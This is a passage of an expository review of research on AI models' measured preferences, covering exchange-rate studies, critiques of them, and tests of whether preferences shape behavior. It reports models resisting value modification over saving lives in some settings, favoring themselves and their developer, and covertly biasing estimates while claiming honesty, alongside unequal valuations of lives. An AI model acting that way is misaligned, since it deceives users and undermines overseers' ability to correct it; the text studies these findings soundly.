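The researchers assumed that a model values the outcome of a game according to

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − g × payoff gap + e × environmental benefit

where m, g and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money. Suppose only money matters, and each token paid into the fund returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. The giver loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8, so giving is worthwhile if 0.8a is greater than 0.4(1 − a), which means a must exceed one third.

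A model that gives nothing may care little about its partner, or it may have made a mistake. The researchers added parameters for how reliably a model picks the action it values most, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. They then looked for the combinations of preferences and mistakes that best explained the choices. Their predictions of new choices were worse when they left out the mistakes.

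They also estimated the same preferences from 15 sets of questions like those economists put to people, such as how to divide money with a stranger. When answering these questions, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own and gave the environment considerable weight. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight and usually gave the environment much less. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models still earned more for themselves in the final round than their answers predicted.

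Preferences estimated in one game did carry over to the others. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Estimates from one game usually predicted the models' actions in another at least as well as a benchmark that was given each persona's priorities and assumed perfect play. Much of this consistency may come from the instructions, however, since each persona had the same priorities in every game.

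These results suggest that a model's preferences can be fairly consistent across games and still differ from those it expresses in a questionnaire. But Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, and they acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from mistakes. For example, a model that contributes little because it looks only one round ahead can be hard to tell from one that cares little about its partner.

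## Which undesirable valuations were found, and are they what they seem?

*Utility Engineering* presents its most striking results as exchange rates, meaning the number of units of one good that equal one unit of another in value under a fitted utility function. By this measure, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives. But the calculation can turn a slight lean in a model's answers into a large ratio, and critics dispute what the answers mean.

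### How does a lean become a ratio?

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving 500 people in one country from a terminal illness and saving 600 people in another. They estimated a utility for each combination of country and number, then fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people saved and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 is 0, b is the utility of saving one person, and a determines how quickly utility rises with N. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69 × a, so saving 1,000 people instead of 500 adds as much utility as saving two instead of one.

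An exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two curves reach the same height. If countries X and Y have the same a, then

(lives in Y)/(lives in X) = e^((bX − bY)/a)

Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, while b is 1.0 for X and 0.5 for Y. The gap of 0.5 is small on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. But to close it by increasing N, the number of lives in Y, ln N must reach 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is about 12 lives. A chart would then show one life in X as worth about 12 in Y.

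The preference behind this ratio could be quite weak. If every outcome has a variance of 1, the Thurstonian model predicts that the language model would save one person in X over one person in Y only 64 per cent of the time. It would also save twelve people in Y over one person in Y only 64 per cent of the time. The ratio is large mainly because the model barely responds to numbers. With a larger a, the same gaps give much smaller ratios:

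| Gap in b | Exchange rate if a = 0.2 | Exchange rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 20 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

Small errors matter for the same reason. If a is 0.2 and the true gap is between 0.4 and 0.6, the true ratio is between 7 and 20. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves often fitted very well, and that they excluded any group whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve just inside that limit would typically miss its points by about 0.22. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but even a small net error changes the ratio a lot.

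If the two curves have different slopes, the ratio changes with the number of lives compared. Suppose Y's slope, a, is 0.25 and the other numbers stay the same. One life in X is then worth about 7.4 lives in Y, but 1,000 lives in X are worth only about 1,860 in Y, or about 1.9 each.

### Nationality, religion and self

GPT-4o ranked lives in eleven countries from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. This is almost exactly the order of average income from poorest to richest. Arbitrary national prejudices would be unlikely to produce this order, which suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about poverty or need, whether or not it applied what it learned sensibly.

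The researchers used the same method for religion and found that GPT-4o treated one atheist's life as worth about ten Christian lives. In a third experiment, they offered various people and AIs quality-adjusted life years, a health economics unit equal to one year in full health. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AI agents' wellbeing above some people's.

Khan and colleagues found that the differences by nationality disappeared when GPT-4o could answer "No preference", but they didn't repeat this test for religion or for the model's own wellbeing.

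### Politics, power and time

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between 150 proposals for US policy, on subjects such as health care, education and immigration. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. They placed the models and the simulated politicians on a map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The main direction separated left from right, and most of the models were close together, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left.

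The politicians' positions on the map are based on how one model portrayed them, so the distance between GPT-4o and a particular senator means little. The agreement among the models is more reliable, because each model's position is based on its own answers.

The wording of the proposals may exaggerate the models' political lean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists the policies that newer models ranked highest and lowest. Qwen3.5 9B put an expanded child tax credit first and a border wall with mass deportation last. The first proposal's description includes its purpose, reducing child poverty, while the second's lists harsh measures. Researchers could test how much of the ranking reflects the policies themselves by describing each one as its supporters would.

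Training can change these preferences fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play people drawn from US census data, each randomly assigned to one of the two main parties. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer as the assembly did. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly shrank.

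The results on power were more reassuring than those on human lives. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and correlated the scores with each model's utilities. They separated coercive power, which requires physical force, from other kinds. More capable models tended to be more averse to coercive power, although a few highly capable models were exceptions. The correlation with non-coercive power was moderately positive and didn't change with capability. This positive correlation doesn't necessarily mean that models value power itself, because powerful positions are usually attractive in other ways. For example, one outcome was becoming Chief Technology Officer of Google, which also brings money and interesting work.

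The researchers also tested whether models preferred futures in which AIs similar to them reproduce. For each future, the researchers multiplied the benefit to the model's reproduction by how closely the new AIs would resemble the model, then correlated the product with the model's utilities. The correlations were moderate, exceeding 0.5 for some models. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

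They regard hyperbolic discounting in capable models as highly significant too, because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays. If the discount rate k is 0.1 per month, $1,000 in five years is worth about $143 today. Under exponential discounting with the same loss in the first month, it would be worth about $3. But a hyperbolic curve alone doesn't make a model patient. If k is 1, the same $1,000 is worth only about $16.

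### Do newer models value lives unequally?

In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium published a similar experiment on newer models, comparing how they valued lives by race, sex and immigration status. Most of the models valued white people's lives far below those of other groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5 valued lives in the non-white groups almost equally, but a white life at a twentieth of one of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave much the same results as GPT-5.

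Most of the differences by sex were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two thirds of a woman, but GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. In November, Arctotherium added a comparison by political affiliation and again found unequal valuations.

Grok 4 Fast was the exception, valuing lives almost equally across race and sex. Arctotherium believes xAI, Grok's developer, did this deliberately, because the result is close to Elon Musk's views, but gives no evidence from the company. Grok shows that a model can be capable without valuing lives very differently by race or sex.

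Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about immigration raise doubts about what the exchange rates measure. Of the groups compared, Haiku ranked undocumented immigrants highest and "illegal aliens" second lowest, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so they should have received similar scores if the utilities measured how much Haiku valued those people's lives. The model must have been responding at least partly to the connotations of the words.

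Haiku's implied rate between undocumented immigrants and ICE agents was about 7,000 to 1. If a is 0.2, a gap in b of just under 1.8 is enough to produce that rate. Researchers could test whether the racial ratios also depend on connotations by describing the same people differently, for example as "Americans of German descent" instead of "white people".

Some patterns in GPT-4o's answers appear to be more common among models than others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Qwen3.5 9B's highest utilities among countries were for saving 60 people in Bangladesh, Yemen or Sudan, which fits GPT-4o's tendency to favour poorer countries. But among religions, it ranked saving 1,000 Christians near the top and saving one atheist at the bottom. If the researchers offered the same numbers of people for every religion, Qwen valued atheists less than Christians, the reverse of GPT-4o. DeepSeek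 V3.1 also valued atheists relatively little in Arctotherium's tests.

### Does the question ask which news is better?

Soon after the first version of *Utility Engineering* appeared, the writer Nostalgebraist reran some of the experiments with the published code and argued that the models may not read the question as the researchers intended. The question presents the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which state the model would prefer. A model could take this to mean which of two pieces of news it would rather hear, in which case choosing one option doesn't prevent the other from happening.

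Nostalgebraist got the idea from an odd answer. With the options in one order, GPT-4o mini had a 68 per cent chance of choosing to receive $30 over saving a Muslim from a terminal illness. With the order reversed, it was almost certain to save the person. When asked to explain why it chose the money, it wrote that the money would benefit it directly and that the other option gave too little context. It didn't mention that someone would die if it took the money.

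Mantas Mazeika, first author of *Utility Engineering*, couldn't reproduce this answer. In his test, the same model chose the person more than 95 per cent of the time. When Nostalgebraist tried again, the model sometimes leaned towards the money and sometimes strongly favoured the person. Mazeika also noted that sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted ranking, and that models tend to rationalize their choices afterwards. The $30 answer is therefore weak evidence about how models interpret the question.

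Changing the question gave better evidence. Nostalgebraist rewrote the options to specify what happens to both groups. In one option, for example, 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, and in the other, the Muslims survive and the Christians die. If a model already assumed that only one group could survive, this wouldn't change the meaning. Yet GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality:

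| Value of one life | Original wording | Both groups' fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, Nostalgebraist found that one Japanese life was worth about six American lives, compared with roughly ten in the paper. With the new wording, it was worth about 1.7. A ratio can shrink a lot when the underlying gap shrinks only a little, so the logarithms of the ratios better show how much the preferences changed. Measured that way, the rewording removed about 70 per cent of the gap between Japan and the United States and about 80 per cent of the gap between atheists and Christians, but it didn't change the order of the groups in the table.

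Mazeika replied that he and his colleagues had intended the models to judge what each piece of news implied about the world, compared with an assumed baseline. If the question adds that the other group dies, it describes different worlds, so he wouldn't expect exactly the same utilities. He conceded that the models have no single utility function. For instance, letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He maintained that the utilities are still meaningful, because a model's rating of an outcome may depend on how much it can reason about that outcome.

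Nostalgebraist objected that, in that case, the paper shouldn't describe its results as the value of American or Japanese lives. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so learning that someone there has been cured of it is simply good news. If we learned that someone in the United States had been cured, we would be surprised that they had caught it and might worry about an outbreak. Someone who valued both lives equally could reasonably prefer the Nigerian news, but the method would record them as valuing Nigerians above Americans.

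Mazeika answered that the experiment specified terminal illness, which people everywhere suffer from, so the news would have no such implications. He also argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" makes it fairly clear that only one group can survive, and reported that adding it had changed the magnitudes little. But Nostalgebraist pointed out that the published code seemed to omit that phrase for the chart of countries. It was also unclear why spelling out the alternative had shrunk the gaps so much if the question was already clear. Mazeika did not answer this in his next reply, where he said that the conversation was becoming adversarial.

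Nostalgebraist's interpretation explains some of the results better than others. If a terminally ill patient in a poor country is cured, that might imply that medical care there is improving, which would be good news for many other people. It's harder to see what an atheist's cure would imply that a Christian's wouldn't. Yet the rewording reduced the gap between religions even more than the gap between countries.

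The rewording may have had this effect because it put the names of both groups in both options. If GPT-4o reacts to how sympathetic a group's name sounds, much of that reaction would then cancel out. This is plausible because Haiku treated "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" differently. Under either explanation, the original ratios partly measured something other than the value of a life.

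### What would the ratios predict?

The researcher Olli Järviniemi questioned the paper's description of GPT-4o as willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Without context, Järviniemi wrote, this sounds like a prediction about what the model would do. For example, it might give military advice that sacrifices nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person, multiply the benefits of charities that save Japanese lives by ten, or, if it ran a company, accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. Researchers could simulate these situations and vary only the people's nationality, but Järviniemi thought the forced choices provided very little evidence about what they would find. A person who thought such a question was absurd might still pick an answer because they had to.

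Mazeika replied that forced choices are common in behavioural economics and that the utility model records arbitrary picks as indifference. This reasonably addresses the worry about arbitrary choices but not Järviniemi's predictions, because a model could answer the questionnaire consistently and still give impartial advice.

Nostalgebraist made a related objection, that language models may answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act in real situations. When someone asks which painting you would save from a burning museum, you can tell that no museum is burning. Models can presumably tell too, since requests in real situations are usually longer, messier and full of practical details.

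According to Mazeika, what a language model says is effectively what it does, and we can study its decisions without making it believe that a scenario is real. He also compared the models to a person who says they hate people from a certain country, which would worry us even without evidence that the person would hurt anyone.

The comparison has some force, because people who express hatred often do treat its targets worse. But the models didn't express hatred, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" when it could. A better comparison might be someone who insists that all nationalities matter equally, but whose answers to hundreds of quick either-or questions show a lean. We would want to know whether the lean affects their decisions, and the questionnaire alone can't tell us. (Experiments on whether stated preferences guide behaviour are the subject of the next section.)

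### Are the models selfish?

Another problem with the evidence that GPT-4o favours itself is that, in the questions about wellbeing, the option the researchers labelled as GPT-4o's own was addressed to "you". Nostalgebraist tried several descriptions on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The model valued life years given to "you" much more than those given to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and valued those much more than life years given to "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture".

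The model evidently didn't treat "you" as another name for an AI assistant. Much of its apparent selfishness may come from text in which "you" refers to a person. The last comparison still shows a preference for being the recipient, since the model valued the same kind of AI more when the question called it "you". But it isn't clear what a year in full health would mean for a language model. Nostalgebraist also tested only a few of the recipients and did not repeat the test on GPT-4o.

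Results from newer models are mixed. In Mikaelson and colleagues' 2025 game, most models did not clearly trade points against threats such as shutdown or deletion. The 2026 study *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models to rank outcomes that included stopping their own shutdown, preventing changes to their values and, for each of seven world regions, preventing one death there. When Sonnet 4.6 made its choices while writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. When it was writing a video blog script, it did so for two regions. When it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no writing task, it ranked preventing the death higher for all seven.

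A model that simply valued itself above people would be unlikely to change its ranking so much for a school essay. The model tested may have chosen what would make a good argument for the essay. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. The result still matters for safety because a test without a writing task would have missed these answers.

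### How much do exchange rates vary between tasks?

In a broader test of exchange rates from the same study, the researchers fitted utilities for 50 outcomes separately for each of the five settings, letting the models reason briefly before they chose. The overall rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, partly because the list included outcomes as different as nuclear war and receiving a dollar. Within the category of human lives, the correlation between the two least similar settings averaged only 0.71, and for Qwen3-30B it was 0.42.

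To calculate exchange rates, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The typical rate between a human life and $1 million varied by a factor of 1.84. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates varied the most, by a factor of 3.68 for the typical pair, and Llama 3.1 8B's varied the least, by a factor of 1.69.

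These figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4o. If outcome A has twice the utility of outcome B, one A isn't necessarily worth two Bs, because utility rises with the logarithm of the number. Dividing by a utility close to zero can also produce enormous rates. And noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. The study's rankings are therefore stronger evidence that the setting matters than the factor of 2.47 is. Depending on the model, an outcome's rank differed significantly between two settings in 12 to 33 per cent of comparisons.

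The setting also affected how the models compared countries. The researchers asked which of two countries had more beautiful people, a more interesting culture, or better "vibes". On these subjective questions, the Claude, Qwen and Mistral models generally favoured countries in the Global South (the world's mostly poorer regions). All five models favoured these countries more than usual when writing a video blog script, and less than usual when asked the plain question with no writing task. The plain question used in most studies therefore also affects the answers, and we can't treat it as a neutral measure.

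### Which findings survive?

Models probably do favour lives in poorer countries when forced to choose. The pattern persisted when Nostalgebraist reworded the questions, and something like it appears in newer models from other developers. But its size changes so much with the wording that none of the published ratios should be read as the value a model places on a life. We can't say how large the racial preferences in newer models are until they have been tested with reworded questions too. Testing different names for the same group would be just as important.

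The political lean is better supported because it depends only on which policies the models choose, not on an exchange rate, and it appears in many models, including newer ones. The aversion to coercive power is similar, although models trained to be harmless could be expected to give those answers. The claim that models value themselves above people is the weakest because it depends on what "you" means in one study and on the writing task in another.

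Even the reduced ratios would matter if they affected real decisions. A hospital couldn't accept a triage system that valued one Japanese patient as highly as 1.7 American patients. Researchers could test for this by giving a model realistic patient records, changing only the nationality, and seeing whether its decisions change.

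## Do these preferences guide what models do?

Valuing some people's lives above others' would matter most if models acted on it, for example by writing a weaker grant proposal when success would help a country they rank low. In experiments so far, whether a model prefers the outcome of its work has had little or no effect on how well it does that work. Models' preferences do show up in their advice, refusals and estimates, but it is often unclear whether the preferences cause this behavior.

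### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman offered models their preferred outcomes as prizes. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, first chose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each area. These functions predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case, so the models' stated preferences were highly coherent by the usual standard.

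The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided which text was better.

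The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. If the preference made no difference, we would expect 50 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't vary the quality of their writing, or if the judges couldn't detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons. In the first, the prize was always healthcare at a children's hospital, and one of the two prompts also urged the model to make its best effort. In the second, one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". In the third, one prompt offered a harmful cause as the prize and the other offered no prize.

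| Share of wins for the first version | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort, against none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful cause, against no prize | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

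The plea for effort reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made the texts longer and their vocabulary more varied or unusual on most tasks, so the judges were responding to real differences. Texts written for a preferred outcome were no better than those written for the children's hospital without a plea (48.6 per cent). The models had room to improve on those hospital texts, because texts written with the plea easily beat them.

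The models wrote worse for harmful causes, even when outright refusals were excluded. This suggests that they didn't simply ignore the sentence about the prize. However, they may have been partly refusing a request they were trained to avoid, which wouldn't require believing that the sponsor existed.

None of these controls shows that a prize can make a model write better. The plea and the "world-class" label are close to instructions, which models learn to follow in training, and the harmful causes only made the writing worse. We therefore can't tell whether the models were indifferent to these particular outcomes or whether promised prizes never motivate them. Either way, the fitted utilities didn't act as incentives here.

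Larger differences in utility didn't reliably make the preferred side win more often either. It won most often, 57.3 per cent of the time, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences, but its share of wins didn't rise steadily across the other nine tenths. The low-ranked policies included a national abortion ban and mass deportation. Some models may have treated these as harmful causes and written worse for them, which would raise the preferred side's share even if the models put no extra effort into that side.

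The test also didn't isolate bias between groups, because many pairs of outcomes differed in how many people were saved as well as in who they were. Among religions, for instance, each model's three highest-ranked outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest saved one. But if the difference between saving 1,000 people and saving one doesn't affect an essay, a preference between two nationalities probably won't either.

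A small effect remains possible. The judges picked a winner in fewer than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and the confidence interval includes win rates of almost 54 per cent for the preferred side. The researchers also told the models to focus only on the task, which may have encouraged them to ignore the prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference, but the researchers did not test the most capable models available.

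Writing quality may also be a poor measure of preferences. Developers train models to do all legitimate work well, and a conscientious translator would take equal care whether the fee went to pandas or giraffes. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the experiment on people, so we don't know how much human writing would have varied. Their result is good evidence that a model can have a coherent ranking without working harder for what it ranks higher, but it doesn't show what a model will do when its task is to favour one thing over another.

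### Whom do models recommend, and whom do they refuse?

Advice gives a model more opportunity to act on its preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models by asking them to compare every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients. To check the results, they had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

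The researchers gave the models two donation tasks without telling them to use their own preferences. In the first, they asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should donate to, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' preferences. In the second, the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, and the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations are so high that the preference and donation questions may be nearly the same. The models' advice about pairs matched their preferences between pairs at least as well as their direct rankings did. A model might answer both questions by judging which organisation does more good or has a better reputation, and we would want its advice to reflect such a judgment. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have led them to give their own views. Preference and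 advice can differ, as they did for films, where models' preferences were only weakly related to what they would recommend to a general audience.

Refusals offer a measure of behavior that is less like asking models for their preferences again. Models often declined to recommend a recipient, so Slama and colleagues repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts needed to get a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

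The reasons given for refusing also varied with the models' preferences. When three of the models refused to advise on their most preferred recipients, 96 to 99 per cent of the refusals described the choice as a personal decision. For the least preferred recipients, only 51 to 61 per cent did, and many of the others cited neutrality. A user could not see this pattern from a single refusal. Controversy could explain some of it, because models may learn both to rank controversial organisations low and to avoid discussing them.

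The same preferences had much less effect on performance. The models were told that correct answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

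The researchers found no effect in any model on general assistant tasks or hacking challenges. They used only ten recipients and a few dozen tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences on their work. If so, that influence could return in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker helpfulness training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to guide behaviour. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

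### Can preferences bias an answer that should be neutral?

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in answers that are hard for a user to check. In one test, they asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, in which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In other trials, a low estimate would benefit the good cause.

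The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so an unbiased model should help the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

In one example, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while writing in its reasoning that it was giving an honest answer. Qwen3.6 often wrote openly that it was aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause. Betley and colleagues call bias that a model doesn't disclose "covert value leakage".

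This test may have produced different results from the essay competition because a model could help the good cause just by choosing a convenient number from a wide range of plausible ones, whereas in the competition it had to write a better essay.

The bias may also come partly from a tendency to please the user, who would presumably rather support a good cause. The bias was about as strong as in any other version when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. In another version, the estimate decided whether the user or the friend picked the charity, and Claude models tended to give estimates that let the user pick.

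Other tests found that some models favoured their own developer. In one, a user asked for research papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but less interesting one. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful in 50 per cent of answers when the new offer came from Anthropic, its developer, but in only 15 per cent when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias in this test.

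In most of these tests, the researchers inferred a model's values from the bias itself, so the tests don't show that a ranking measured in advance predicts behavior. Two other experiments come closer to showing that.

In the first experiment, models rated how much they liked each of 100 leisure activities. In new conversations, a group of friends asked them to pick one of two activities completely at random. The table gives the correlation between a model's ratings and how often it picked each activity. The researchers tested each model without tools, with a tool that gave the exact time, and with a tool that flipped a coin.

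| Model (reasoning setting) | No tool | Exact time | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Models often saw the time before choosing a rule for which activity it meant, so they could pick a rule that gave the activity they liked better. They could have used the time fairly by choosing the rule beforehand, for example that an even last digit meant the first activity. A coin flip left less room to choose the rule afterward because heads naturally stands for the first option.

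The models may still have been trying to do what was best for users. GPT-5.5's ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted its choices almost as well as its own preferences did (0.80 against 0.82), and Opus 4.8's ratings predicted its choices better than its preferences did. For Opus 4.7 and Gemini, these ratings explained little beyond what the models' preferences already explained.

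The second experiment measured persistence. The researchers told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They also asked each model how much it would like a donation to go to each recipient. The correlation between this stated preference and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

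This is the best evidence that preferences sometimes affect effort. But it covers only about 15 recipients, so the weakest correlation could be due to chance. Giving up early could also be a mild form of refusal. GPT-5.5 refused 16 of 50 requests to send money to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers excluded these refusals, but the same reluctance might have made the model quit sooner when it did try.

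### Do models act on the priorities they state?

A model may have orderly preferences that guide its decisions and still describe them wrongly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this with medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave models information about a patient and asked how likely an illness was. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision.

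If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a model is asked how bad each outcome is, and it rates a missed illness at 4, a false alarm at 1 and deferring at 0.5. If p is the probability of illness, the model should rule out the illness when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. If it actually defers up to p = 0.8, it is acting as if it had rated deferring at only 0.2.

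Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained models' decisions. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The decisions were fairly consistent with the estimated costs, but all the models struggled to describe those costs accurately or to adopt different ones specified in the prompt.

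The method assumes that a model bases its decisions on the probabilities it reports. If it doesn't, the estimated costs will be wrong, though the researchers report that their results changed little when they asked for the probabilities differently. Such a mismatch would resemble the one Abels and colleagues found between models' answers to questionnaires and their behavior in games.

### Can a hidden good or bad state change a choice?

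The studies so far mostly compare two kinds of behaviour, so they can't show that anything inside a model causes both. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used a technique called activation steering to change models' internal activations directly. They compared the activations produced by passages about states such as contentment and relief with those produced by passages about distress and dread. They then added a pattern based on the difference to a model's activations to make them more positive or more negative.

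A model described visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steered it only during its visits to one of them, then switched the steering off and asked where it would like to continue. Models tended to choose the steered zone when the steering had been positive and avoid it when the steering had been negative.

The steering also changed what the models wrote, so they might have been reacting to their own cheerful or gloomy descriptions. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the models write the descriptions without steering, then steered them only while they reread the text about one zone. The words were identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the models' earlier processing differed. Five of the seven models still favoured the zone with more positive steering, and random patterns of the same strength had much smaller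 effects.

The effect was nearly absent in a base model and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers.

The models seem to have stored a judgment that the zone was good or bad, so this result doesn't mean that they were seeking good feelings for themselves. When the text described someone else's visits, steering during those visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did. The steering also changed the model's prediction of where a third person, who had never visited either zone, would go.

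In a further test, one model, OLMo 2 32B, could use a tool to remove the steering. It did so on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random patterns. It did not reliably give itself positive steering when it could. However, the negative steering was active while the model decided whether to remove it, so the model may have removed it more often simply because its output seemed to have gone wrong.

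The experiments provide causal evidence that an internal sense of good and bad can influence a model's later choice. In the main experiments, however, the model only named a zone. The experiments also do not test whether a model's ranking of outcomes, such as lives saved, works the same way.

### Does conduct become more random on long tasks?

A forced choice takes one step, but acting on a preference can take hundreds. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that their behaviour is less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by examining whether models' errors are systematic or random.

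They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0, however bad the mistake.

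In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and those attempts had similar accuracy. Confusion could still cause both long reasoning and erratic answers.

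The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The measure can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a program must pass a single test, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
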